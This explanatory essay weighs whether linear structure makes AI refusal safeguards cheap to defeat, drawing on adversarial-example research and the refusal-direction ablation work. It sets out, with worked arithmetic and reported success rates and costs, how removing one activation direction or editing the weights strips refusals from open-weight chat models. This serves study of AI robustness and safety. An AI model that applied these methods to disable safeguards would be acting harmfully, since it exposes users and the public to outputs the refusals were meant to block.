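# Does linear structure make safety features easy targets for attackers?

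## What does "linear" mean here, and what makes an attack cheap?

Developers train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to decline requests that look harmful, a behaviour researchers call refusal. Companies also add safeguards when they deploy a model and monitor its use afterwards. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes this layering as defence-in-depth. But refusal is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who downloads a model gets its refusal without the company's other safeguards or monitoring.

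Attackers often get past a model's refusals with little effort, and one proposed explanation is the model's linear structure. Neural networks compute largely by scaling and adding, which are linear operations, and two papers a decade apart suggest that this is a weakness. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that image classifiers are easy to fool because they behave almost linearly around each input. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that chat models largely stop refusing when a single direction is removed from their internal activations. Whether the two papers describe the same weakness depends on what "linear" means in each.

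### From text to a refusal

A chat model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A list like this, at any stage of the computation, is called an activation. We can think of it as a vector, which is an arrow in a space with one axis for each number in the list.

The usual picture of what happens next comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer of a transformer, the network design behind today's chat models, reads from that vector, computes something, and adds the result back:

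new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back linearly, but the computation in between is nonlinear. That output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. Mechanically, a refusal is a high probability on openings like "I'm sorry", so somewhere between the request and that first word, the model must write something into the stream that makes such an opening likely.

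Models learn to refuse harmful requests through fine-tuning. After pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, a model will often answer a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers then fine-tune it on prompts paired with the replies they want, including some harmful prompts paired with refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on work from 2023, it is often enough for these refusals to make up about 5% of the pairs to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

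Results are worse on harder tests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised. The pretrained model gave harmful answers to 65.5% of them. Training on good replies to imitate reduced this only to 34.3%, while training on written reasoning about why a request is or isn't safe reduced it to 6.7%, and training on pairs of better and worse replies reduced it to 1.2%. The imitation-trained model also refused 59.6% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 6.0% before training.

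Large developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and a scoring system rewards the good ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring used for GPT-5, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A very helpful but dangerous reply gets 1 × 0 = 0, while a cautious overview might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A model trained this way has a less sharp divide between answering and declining than the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, and findings about that divide may not apply to it.

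### Taking a direction out of a vector

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and their average was (1, 1, 1) over many harmless requests and (5, 4, 1) over many harmful ones. Subtracting the first average from the second gives (4, 3, 0), an arrow of length 5. Dividing by 5 gives an arrow of length 1, (0.8, 0.6, 0), which is the refusal direction. Researchers find it the same way in real models.

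Suppose a harmful request has activation x = (6, 2, 1). Its component along the direction r = (0.8, 0.6, 0) is how far x extends in that direction. We find it by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results: 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 = 6. The projection, which is the part of x that lies on the direction, is 6 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (4.8, 3.6, 0). Subtracting it from x leaves x′ = (1.2, −1.6, 1), whose component along r is 0.96 − 0.96 = 0. In symbols, x′ = x − (r·x)r. Arditi and colleagues call this operation directional ablation.

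The same subtraction moves both averages to the same point, (−0.12, 0.16, 1). A linear predictor multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, proves that no such predictor can beat a constant guess about which group an activation belongs to if, and only if, the groups have equal averages. One subtraction is therefore enough to stop every linear predictor from telling these two groups apart. Nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) tests for this. Since a model's own later layers are nonlinear, it takes an experiment to find out whether ablation stops refusal.

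### Four claims under one word

The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in 11 new papers in 2023 and 447 in 2025, by the count of Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, who complain that the papers don't mean the same thing by it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and call it a family of claims. For the safety question, four need separating:

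- Linear encoding: the model represents a concept, such as harmfulness, by how far an activation extends along one direction.
- Local linearity: near a given input, the model's output changes almost in proportion to the change in the input.
- Low-dimensional control: removing a few directions from the activations is enough to remove a behaviour.
- A small weight subspace: the changes that safety training makes to the weights lie along few directions in the space of possible weight changes.

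Only local linearity was at issue in 2014. The 2024 experiment was a test of low-dimensional control. The claim about weights has its own procedure, which Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, set out: subtract the weights before safety training from the weights after it, and keep the directions in which the difference is largest. (In five models they found no such subspace that was specific to safety.)

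Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as an invented example shows. Take two coordinates out of thousands. Suppose harmless requests fall on a ring of radius 1 in that plane, harmful ones fall on a ring of radius 3 with the same centre, and the model refuses when the radius exceeds 2. Both rings average out to their common centre, so no linear reader can tell them apart, and linear encoding fails. Low-dimensional control still holds, because setting both coordinates to zero stops every refusal. Local linearity also holds if we treat the two coordinates as the input and the radius as the output. From the point (3, 0), a step of 0.1 towards the centre shortens the radius by 0.1, and a step of 0.2 shortens it by 0.2. Rings also occur in real models. Lee and colleagues list experiments in which language models place the days of the week on a circle.

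Copying the same harm signal onto 100 axes doesn't protect a model, because the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests is then a single direction along all 100 axes, and one projection removes every copy. For real protection, the axes have to carry different information. Suppose each of 100 equally common kinds of harmful request has its own axis, which reads 1 for a request of that kind and 0 otherwise, and the model refuses if any axis reads above 0.5. Harmfulness is still linearly encoded, since the readings sum to 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The refusal direction points equally along all the axes. Removing it from a fraud request lowers the fraud reading only from 1 to 0.99, so the model still refuses, even though no linear reader can now separate harmful requests from harmless ones. To stop every refusal, an attacker must remove at least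 50 directions, because each kind's reading on its own axis must fall by at least 0.5, and removing one direction lowers these 100 readings by at most 1 in total.

If a later layer combines the 100 readings along one final axis, and refusal depends only on that axis, then removing the axis stops every refusal. Control is therefore one-dimensional. But safety training had to build 100 separate detectors, and the weight changes that built them may not fit in any small subspace.

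A concept can also lie along a single direction that nothing later in the model uses. Lee and colleagues stress this difference between forming a representation and using it. A probe, which is a linear predictor trained on a model's activations, can show that information is present, but only an intervention can show that the model relies on it. Whether a probe finds the information can also depend on how researchers word the concept. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes for whether a piece was black or white were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

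Yao and colleagues point out a smaller ambiguity in the refusal experiments. Arditi and colleagues cause refusal by adding a vector, whose length matters, and prevent it by removing a direction, for which length is irrelevant. Both operations work, but they are not quite evidence about the same object, even though the term "the refusal direction" refers to both.

### Three routes, and what each costs

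An attacker with white-box access can read and change a model's weights and activations. Directional ablation is one edit this access allows. Anyone has white-box access to an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, and a thief who steals a closed model has it too. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that the best open models trail the closed ones by only several months.

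An optimized prompt is text, found by automated search, that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. It leaves the model unchanged, and using it requires only a chat window. Finding one may require more access. Some searches use the model's weights to calculate how changing each token would shift the output, while others need only the model's replies.

Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, changes a model's weights and doesn't require the attacker to know anything about directions. If the weights are open, the attacker can fine-tune them without restriction. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of their closed models, but they can at least screen the training data.

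Besides access, an attack needs data and computation. Arditi and colleagues computed their averages from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, with 32 more of each for validation, and needed no examples of harmful answers. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured computation by counting forward passes (runs of the model) and backward passes (calculations of how the output depends on each internal number). Attacks that altered activations or weights needed fewer passes than the leading prompt searches. So the attacks that require the most access can require the least data or computation, and whether an attack is cheap depends on who is attacking.

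Finally, an attack is less useful if it wrecks the model's other abilities, because the model then agrees to requests it can't help with. How much damage ablation does depends on how later layers read other features, not only on how much those features overlap with the refusal direction. For example, if the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the model marks medical topics by writing (0.6, 0.8), the two partly overlap, and ablation turns the topic vector into (0, 0.8). If a later layer reads the topic with the weights (0.6, 0.8), its reading falls from 1 to 0.64. If it reads with (0, 1.25), the reading stays at 1, because those weights don't use the refusal component. The framework in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) allows for this second case, since the direction along which a model writes a concept need not match the one that best reads it out.

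Researchers use ability tests to measure how much an attack reduces a model's abilities. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10%. They grade harmfulness from 0 to 1 by whether answers are compliant, specific and convincing. All 21 open-weight models in their main comparison had at least one attack that stayed within the limit and scored above 0.74. Many other studies instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. The judge is usually another model, and the rate depends on which judge is used. Arditi and colleagues scored refusals by looking for stock phrases, and added a separate safety classifier because a reply without an apology may still be useless.

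### The argument in premises

Cheapness, then, is well documented for open models. The claim that linear structure explains it can be put like this:

1. Chat models linearly encode the difference between requests they refuse and requests they answer.
2. A few directions control refusal, and removing them leaves most other abilities intact.
3. Because of this, an attacker with white-box access can find and remove those directions with little data and computation.
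4. Optimized prompts and fine-tuning exploit the same structure. Prompts shift activations away from the refusal directions, and local linearity makes the shift easy to find; fine-tuning does it through weight changes in a small subspace.
5. A safeguard without this structure would cost attackers much more to defeat.
6. Therefore linear structure is what makes refusal cheap to defeat.

Premises 1 to 3 concern a single route, and experiments on ordinary models can test them fairly directly. Premise 4 covers the other two routes and depends on all four senses of "linear" at once, so it has the most ways to be false. Premise 5 is a comparison with models that mostly don't exist yet. If someone built the model with 100 separate axes and a short run of fine-tuning still removed its refusals, the conclusion would be false even if the first three premises were true of every chat model on the market.

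## Does locally linear behaviour cause adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change to a photograph can be too small for a person to see. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas researchers had first suspected that the networks were too non-linear. Premise 4 of the argument above relies on this reasoning, because it assumes that local linearity makes a damaging change easy to find.

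### Many small changes add up

A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, with a threshold. An attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. This limit is based on how digital images are stored. Using 8 bits per pixel allows only 256 levels of brightness, so a classifier's output should not depend on changes smaller than one level.

If the attacker adds a perturbation η to the image x, the score becomes

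w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Pixel i contributes wᵢηᵢ to the shift. This is largest, at ε|wᵢ|, when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. So the best perturbation is η = ε·sign(w). With n pixels whose weights have average magnitude m, it shifts the score by εmn.

Let n be 100,000, somewhat fewer than the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Let every weight have size 0.1, and let ε be 0.01. Each pixel value then adds only 0.001, but together they add 100. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.001 × √100,000, or about 0.3. The chosen perturbation has about 300 times the effect of random noise of the same size, so a classifier can be steady under the noise and still fail against the attack.

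A deep network has no single list of weights. It does have a gradient at each image, which is a list of numbers giving how fast the loss rises as each pixel changes. (The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability.) Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient in the place of w:

η = ε·sign(gradient of the loss)

They called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one backward pass through the network. If the loss is linear around the image, no perturbation within the limit raises it more, and the increase is εmn, where m is now the average size of the gradient's entries. They expected deep networks to be close enough to linear for this to work, because designers choose near-linear parts. The ReLU, for example, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Near-linearity makes networks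 easier to train and, on this view, also easier to fool.

### The evidence from 2014

Most of the original tests used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. People can see a change that large but can still read the digits. A softmax classifier, which is linear except for a last step that turns scores into probabilities, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. Much smaller changes can be enough to cause errors on photographs. In one example, an ε of 0.007, about one brightness level, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

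Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a maxout network on a mixture of ordinary digits and altered ones, generating new altered digits as the network changed. Its error on adversarial examples fell to 17.9%. As controls, they trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size. Randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel left the error at 86.2%, and drawing each pixel's change uniformly from between −ε and ε left it at 90.4%. The formula predicts this failure, since random noise hardly changes the score and the network therefore learns little from it.

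Linearity could also explain why an image that fools one model often fools another. Models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation that lines up with one model's weights also lines up with another's. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain stored points, agreed with the maxout network in only 54.3% of such cases. The RBF network still got 55.4% of adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those answers was 1.2%. Every deeper RBF network that was non-linear enough to resist attack also fit its training data poorly.

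All this is good evidence that the gradient at an image points towards adversarial examples. It is weaker evidence that a network stays close to linear between the image and those examples, and it doesn't settle whether a linear model has to be easy to fool.

### Linear classifiers that resist attack

A shift of 100 does not change the classification if the score is 1,000 above the threshold. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) argues that adding pixels to an image increases the shift εmn but can increase the score w·x just as much. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling either one on 99% of the digits required changing the pixels by about 0.16 on average (as a root mean square),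 even though the larger images had about 50 times as many pixels.

They also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. In their images of 100 × 100 pixels, the left half is random noise and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier gives the left half weights near 0 and the right half weights near 1. A black right half therefore scores about 0, a white one scores about 5,000, and the threshold is near 2,500. To reach the threshold, an attacker must change every pixel on the right by 0.5, which turns that half grey. A person would also place this image between the two classes.

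So neither linearity nor a large number of pixels is enough. A narrower version of the 2014 argument still holds, though, because many pixels let a classifier rely on very faint evidence. In the example with 100,000 pixels and weights of size 0.1, suppose one class raises each pixel's value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, the other class lowers it by 0.01, and random variation in each pixel has a standard deviation of 1, which is 100 times larger. Scores then average 100 for one class and −100 for the other, with a standard deviation of about 32, so a threshold at 0 gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time. The classifier reaches this accuracy only by adding up evidence from all 100,000 pixels, and an attacker can reverse that evidence by changing each pixel by 0.02, which moves a typical image's score from 100 to −100.

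Tanay and Griffin offer a different explanation, which they call boundary tilting. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images, so they hardly vary along some directions. A classifier can rely heavily on such a direction without losing accuracy, and the boundary between its classes then runs very close to the data.

Suppose each image has two coordinates. The first is near 1 for one class and near −1 for the other, and the second is always within 0.001 of 0. Classifier A uses the first coordinate as its score. Classifier B uses the first coordinate plus 100 times the second. On natural images the extra term is at most 0.1, so B makes no more mistakes than A. But to bring a score of 1 down to 0, an attacker has to move the image by 1 against A and by only 0.01 against B. Tanay and Griffin calculate a similar case in which the variance of the data is a million times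 smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary through most of a right angle then changes the answer for only 0.2% of inputs. In their experiments with linear classifiers, the boundary tilted more when training did too little to keep the classifier from fitting noise.

Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so it doesn't prove that the boundaries of deep networks tilt in this way. They point out that the perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet, a deep network, look like noise. A and B are both perfectly linear, but one is 100 times easier to fool because its score reacts more strongly to a small change, relative to the score's distance from the threshold.

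### How straight is the path to an adversarial example?

A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces that meet at kinks. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) found a way to identify every piece along a line between two inputs, and used it to test the 2014 explanation. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, whereas it would stay within one if the network were linear between them. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the path produced by the fast gradient sign method crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a path in a random direction, although in about a quarter of cases it crossed fewer.

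If a path crossed many pieces with nearly the same slope, the gradient at the start would still be a good guide. To check this, Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the path. The average error was above 250%, and they conclude that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

That seems right for strict linearity, but the attack requires much less. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a perturbation only has to have a positive dot product with the gradient, meaning it points at least somewhat in the direction that increases the loss. The gradient can change a great deal along the way while the loss keeps rising.

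Comparing one-step and many-step attacks shows how much curvature matters in practice. If the loss were linear, the fast gradient sign method would find the worst perturbation in one step, and more steps wouldn't help. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, allowing changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. One step reduced its accuracy to 38.0%, while twenty steps, with a fresh gradient each time, reduced it to 0.2%. In ordinary networks, then, a single gradient helps an attacker, but the loss curves too much for it to find the best attack.

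### Straighter networks are harder to fool

Experiments have found that making a network more linear makes it more resistant to attack, which is the opposite of what we would expect if linearity caused adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and found that the loss around each image became much less curved. After this fine-tuning, the network was 61.0% accurate under a one-step attack and 56.9% accurate under a twenty-step attack.

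Lower curvature might have been only a side effect of adversarial training, so they also trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. Under attacks of up to 8 levels, such a network kept 36.3% accuracy, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training and 43.7% after adversarial training. They describe linearity as "beneficial for robustness".

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to make its loss more linear near each input. They penalised γ, the largest gap within the attacker's limit between the true loss and the straight-line prediction from the gradient. They also penalised the change that the gradient predicts. The network kept 47.0% accuracy under attacks of up to 4 levels, while adversarial training gave 39.7% and took five times as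 long.

These results don't contradict the εmn argument, because the damage depends on the size of the gradient as well as on how constant the gradient is. Qin and colleagues prove that

change in loss ≤ |η·gradient| + γ

When the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the first term has a maximum of εmn, so the 2014 formula covers only one of the two terms. In a perfectly linear network, γ is 0, but the first term can still be large or small.

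We can see how the two terms interact along a single path. Suppose a model makes a mistake once its loss has risen by 1, and the loss rises by slope × distance + ½ × curvature × distance². The distance the attacker has to cover is then:

| Slope at the start | Curvature | Distance to a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |

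A locally linear loss can be the easiest or the hardest to attack, depending on how steep its slope is. A gentle slope gives little protection when the curvature is high, because the loss soon steepens.

Measurements on a modern network fit this picture. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, summed the absolute values of the gradient's entries (mn in the notation used here) for two versions of the image classifier Swin-B. The total averaged 3,892 in the ordinary version, which had 0% accuracy under attack, and 37 in an adversarially trained version, which had 56%. They then trained a Swin network with a penalty on this total alone, measured only at natural images, and it reached 51.6% accuracy under attack. A small gradient at an image helps only if it stays small nearby. The same penalty failed in a network with ReLUs,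 whose gradient jumps at every kink, and worked once they replaced the ReLUs with smooth functions.

In these experiments, "more linear" refers to the loss, which the penalties act on. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. It bends as the classifier's scores change, so it can stay nearly straight around an image only if the scores hardly move there. Qin and colleagues show that, apart from an approximation error, the gradient term can't exceed √(2γ/p), where p is the probability of the right answer. With p = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 0.5. A penalty on γ therefore shrinks the gradient term as well, and a CIFAR-10 network that they trained with this penalty alone kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack. A linear classifier with large weights is very different, because its scores are perfectly linear but its loss can bend sharply.

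High curvature can also make a network look safer than it is. When Qin and colleagues ran adversarial training with attacks of only one or two gradient steps, γ rose to around 10, versus around 0.1 with four or more steps. The jagged loss misdirects simple gradient attacks, but the strongest attack cut accuracy to 0.0%. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) proposes a penalty on non-linearity to prevent this kind of collapse. The 17.9% error from 2014 is probably too low for the same reason, since both the training and the test used a one-step attack.

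Premise 4 therefore needs more care. The size of the change an attacker needs depends on the gradient, the curvature and the distance to the threshold, while the amount of searching depends on how well one gradient predicts the next. Local linearity makes the search easier, but it doesn't guarantee that a small change will succeed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that robust networks are, oddly, easier to fool in one sense, since a simple attack does almost as well on them as an elaborate one.

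### Features that share dimensions

One recent explanation of why training produces a classifier this sensitive to tiny changes starts with how networks store information. Features are properties of the input, such as the presence of wheels. A network that encodes features linearly can store more of them than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps usually do little harm because few features are present in any one natural input.

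An attacker can make the effects of these overlaps add up. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. Changing each of them by 0.05 in the right direction shifts the reading of the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. This calculation has the same form as εmn, with overlaps in place of weights. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) present their account in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* as a refinement of the linear one. They argue that linearity lets gradient attacks work and that the overlaps determine which directions are sensitive.

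Most of the evidence comes from toy networks, where researchers know the features in advance. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Such networks use more superposition when each feature is rarer, so Gorton and Lewis varied the rarity across 30 networks. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. The effect also ran in reverse, with adversarial training reducing the number of features stored per dimension.

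Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined which features adversarially trained networks drop. With 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, these networks dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of those levels. However, the strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, so a network lost very little by failing to reconstruct a weak one. It's unclear how well the result would hold with a smaller difference.

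In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly. They took versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to different levels of robustness, and fitted each with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's activations from a few learned directions at a time. The more robust the network, the smaller the reconstruction error. They read this as a sign of less superposition, although a network that computes fewer or simpler features might also be easier to reconstruct. A many-step attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. A one-step attack raised it only to 128.

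None of this shows that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 more robust. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to change superposition directly in a real model, so they can't tell how much of ResNet18's vulnerability it causes.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled whether classes had to overlap in a toy classifier with two linear layers by changing the number of dimensions between the layers. With fewer dimensions than classes, the classes had to overlap, and attacks closely followed the direction that the overlaps predicted (the cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. They counted an attack only if the true class stayed the same, which they could work out exactly in this task. The network is linear in both cases, so the version with as many dimensions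 as classes is a second example, after the black and white half-images, of a linear classifier that can't be fooled by the usual method.

The toy classifiers also suggest that attacks transfer between models because the models' features overlap in similar ways. Attacks made for one network worked on another only 5% of the time when the training data left the networks free to arrange their features in many ways, but 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network. Similar training data would therefore not be enough for attacks to transfer unless it also produced similar overlaps.

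Stevinson and colleagues tested how well the overlaps predicted how far an attack would push an image towards classes unrelated to the attack, using vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. The correlation between the predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when they forced the ten classes through two dimensions and 0.16 when they allowed ten dimensions. With ten dimensions, attacks still succeeded but the overlaps explained much less about them, which fits their claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small during training, had a similar effect to a narrow layer. As it reduced the activations from 29 effective dimensions to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

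### From pixels to a hidden direction

The 2014 argument explains how tiny changes, spread over many inputs, can have a large effect. Directional ablation isn't limited to tiny changes. In the earlier three-number example, it removed a component of 6 from an activation of length about 6.4. An attacker who can edit activations doesn't have to keep the edit within a limit ε, because nobody needs it to be invisible, so the attack doesn't need thousands of small contributions to add up. Ablation can therefore work even where the 2014 explanation fails, and its success isn't evidence for that explanation.

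Reducing the gradient doesn't work against ablation either. Making it 100 times smaller protects an image classifier because the attacker can still change the image only by the same limited amount. But ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero whether it started at 6 or at 600, so making a model less sensitive to small changes along that direction doesn't protect it.

Optimized prompts are closer to the image case, since they act through the input and some searches for them use gradients. But text comes in whole tokens, so replacing one moves the model's input by a jump. The attacker can also replace or add many tokens, and the result need not look like the original. A gradient predicts the effect of such a jump only if the model stays roughly linear over that distance. The gap γ can only grow as the allowed change gets larger, so measurements within 4 brightness levels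 of a photograph are weak evidence of its size for token changes.

The arithmetic of the dot product does carry over. If a later layer reads refusal along one direction, an edit to the activation changes that reading only by the edit's component along the direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3 8B, a random edit of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/64 along any given direction. An edit of the same length aimed along the direction has a component of 1, so an attacker who knows the direction can change the reading about 64 times as much. Chosen signs work better than random ones in an image for the same reason. The size of the edit needed still depends on how far the reading is from the point at which the model stops refusing.

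Superposition may also carry over to language models. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using those 4,096 dimensions, so at least its output directions must overlap. If many features unrelated to harm also overlap the refusal direction, a prompt could lower the refusal reading by activating enough of them. This prediction is fairly specific, but the experiments behind it used toy networks and image classifiers.

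## How much of refusal does one direction control, and what does removing it cost?

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In all 13, removing a single direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. These results are the main support for premise 2 of the argument, that a few directions control refusal, and for premise 3, that an attacker can find and remove them with few resources.

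### Two tests and what they can prove

As in the earlier three-number example, the refusal direction is a difference in means, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Each layer has its own activations, so a real model has many candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues used a separate set of prompts to choose one direction per model, then used it in both tests.

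The first test applied directional ablation throughout the model as it processed each harmful request and generated its reply. Zeroing the component along the refusal direction at only one layer might not work, because a later layer could write it back. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set covering ten kinds of harm, including fraud, malware, disinformation and physical harm. The second test added the difference in means to the model's activations on harmless requests.

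Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal. If the model stops refusing when the direction is removed, nothing else in the model could produce the refusal without it. Adding the direction while the model processes a harmless request tests whether the direction is sufficient. The model has no other reason to refuse such a request, so if it refuses, the added vector was enough to cause the refusal.

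Neither test is enough on its own. Suppose a model refuses when at least one of two internal signals is high. Raising one signal would cause a refusal, but removing it would not prevent refusals that the other signal causes. If the model instead refuses only when both signals are high, removing either one would stop refusal, but raising one on a harmless request would not cause a refusal. A direction that passes both tests behaves more like a bottleneck that the model's assessment of a request must pass through to affect the reply.

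Passing both tests shows that one direction was enough to control refusal on these prompts. The model may still have more than one signal behind that direction, because a single ablation also removes signals that always rise together, like the copies on 100 axes in the earlier example.

It also leaves open what the direction represents. In the three-number example, adding the difference, (4, 3, 0), to the harmless average, (1, 1, 1), gives the harmful average, (5, 4, 1). After the addition, the later layers receive input that resembles a harmful request's, at least on average, so we'd expect the model to refuse. The direction could represent harm or danger just as well as the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 forum post in which they first described the work. They use the name "refusal direction"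 for convenience and make no claim about what the direction means.

According to the post, the experimenters chose among candidate directions only by how well removing each one stopped refusal. They didn't select for the ability to cause refusal, so the second test's finding that the same direction also causes it is more convincing.

Other researchers had already found directions for many concepts and used them to steer models. In 2023 Nina Rimsky and colleagues steered a model along a refusal direction, which changed its answers to multiple-choice questions but didn't reliably stop it from refusing in ordinary text. The refusal paper's new result in 2024 was that ablating the direction reliably stopped refusals in ordinary text in every model tested.

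### Success depends on the system prompt

Arditi and colleagues also made the ablation permanent by changing each model's weights so that no part of the model could write along the refusal direction. The residual stream is a running sum, so if none of its terms has a component along that direction, the total doesn't either. The edited model then needs no further intervention when it runs.

On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with its default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) and 79.9% without it. The edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% with its default system prompt and 74.8% without it.

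The difference is probably due to the default prompts. Llama-2's contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's contains little more than a statement that the model is a helpful assistant. After the edit, a model can still follow instructions, apparently including an instruction in the prompt to decline. The direction may therefore be necessary only for the refusals that safety training put into the weights.

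The higher Llama figure is the relevant one for judging the security of open weights, because an attacker who can edit a model can also delete its system prompt. But the attack requires white-box access, so it doesn't work for someone who can only use a closed model through a chat window.

### What the edit costs

An attacker needs only a few hundred contrasting prompts and a little computation. Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computation costs less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

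The edited models also kept most of their abilities. Their scores changed little on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems), but dropped consistently on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues note that TruthfulQA's topics include conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what chat models learn to refuse. A lower score could mean that an edited model knows less, or only that it has become readier to go along with a false assumption in the question.

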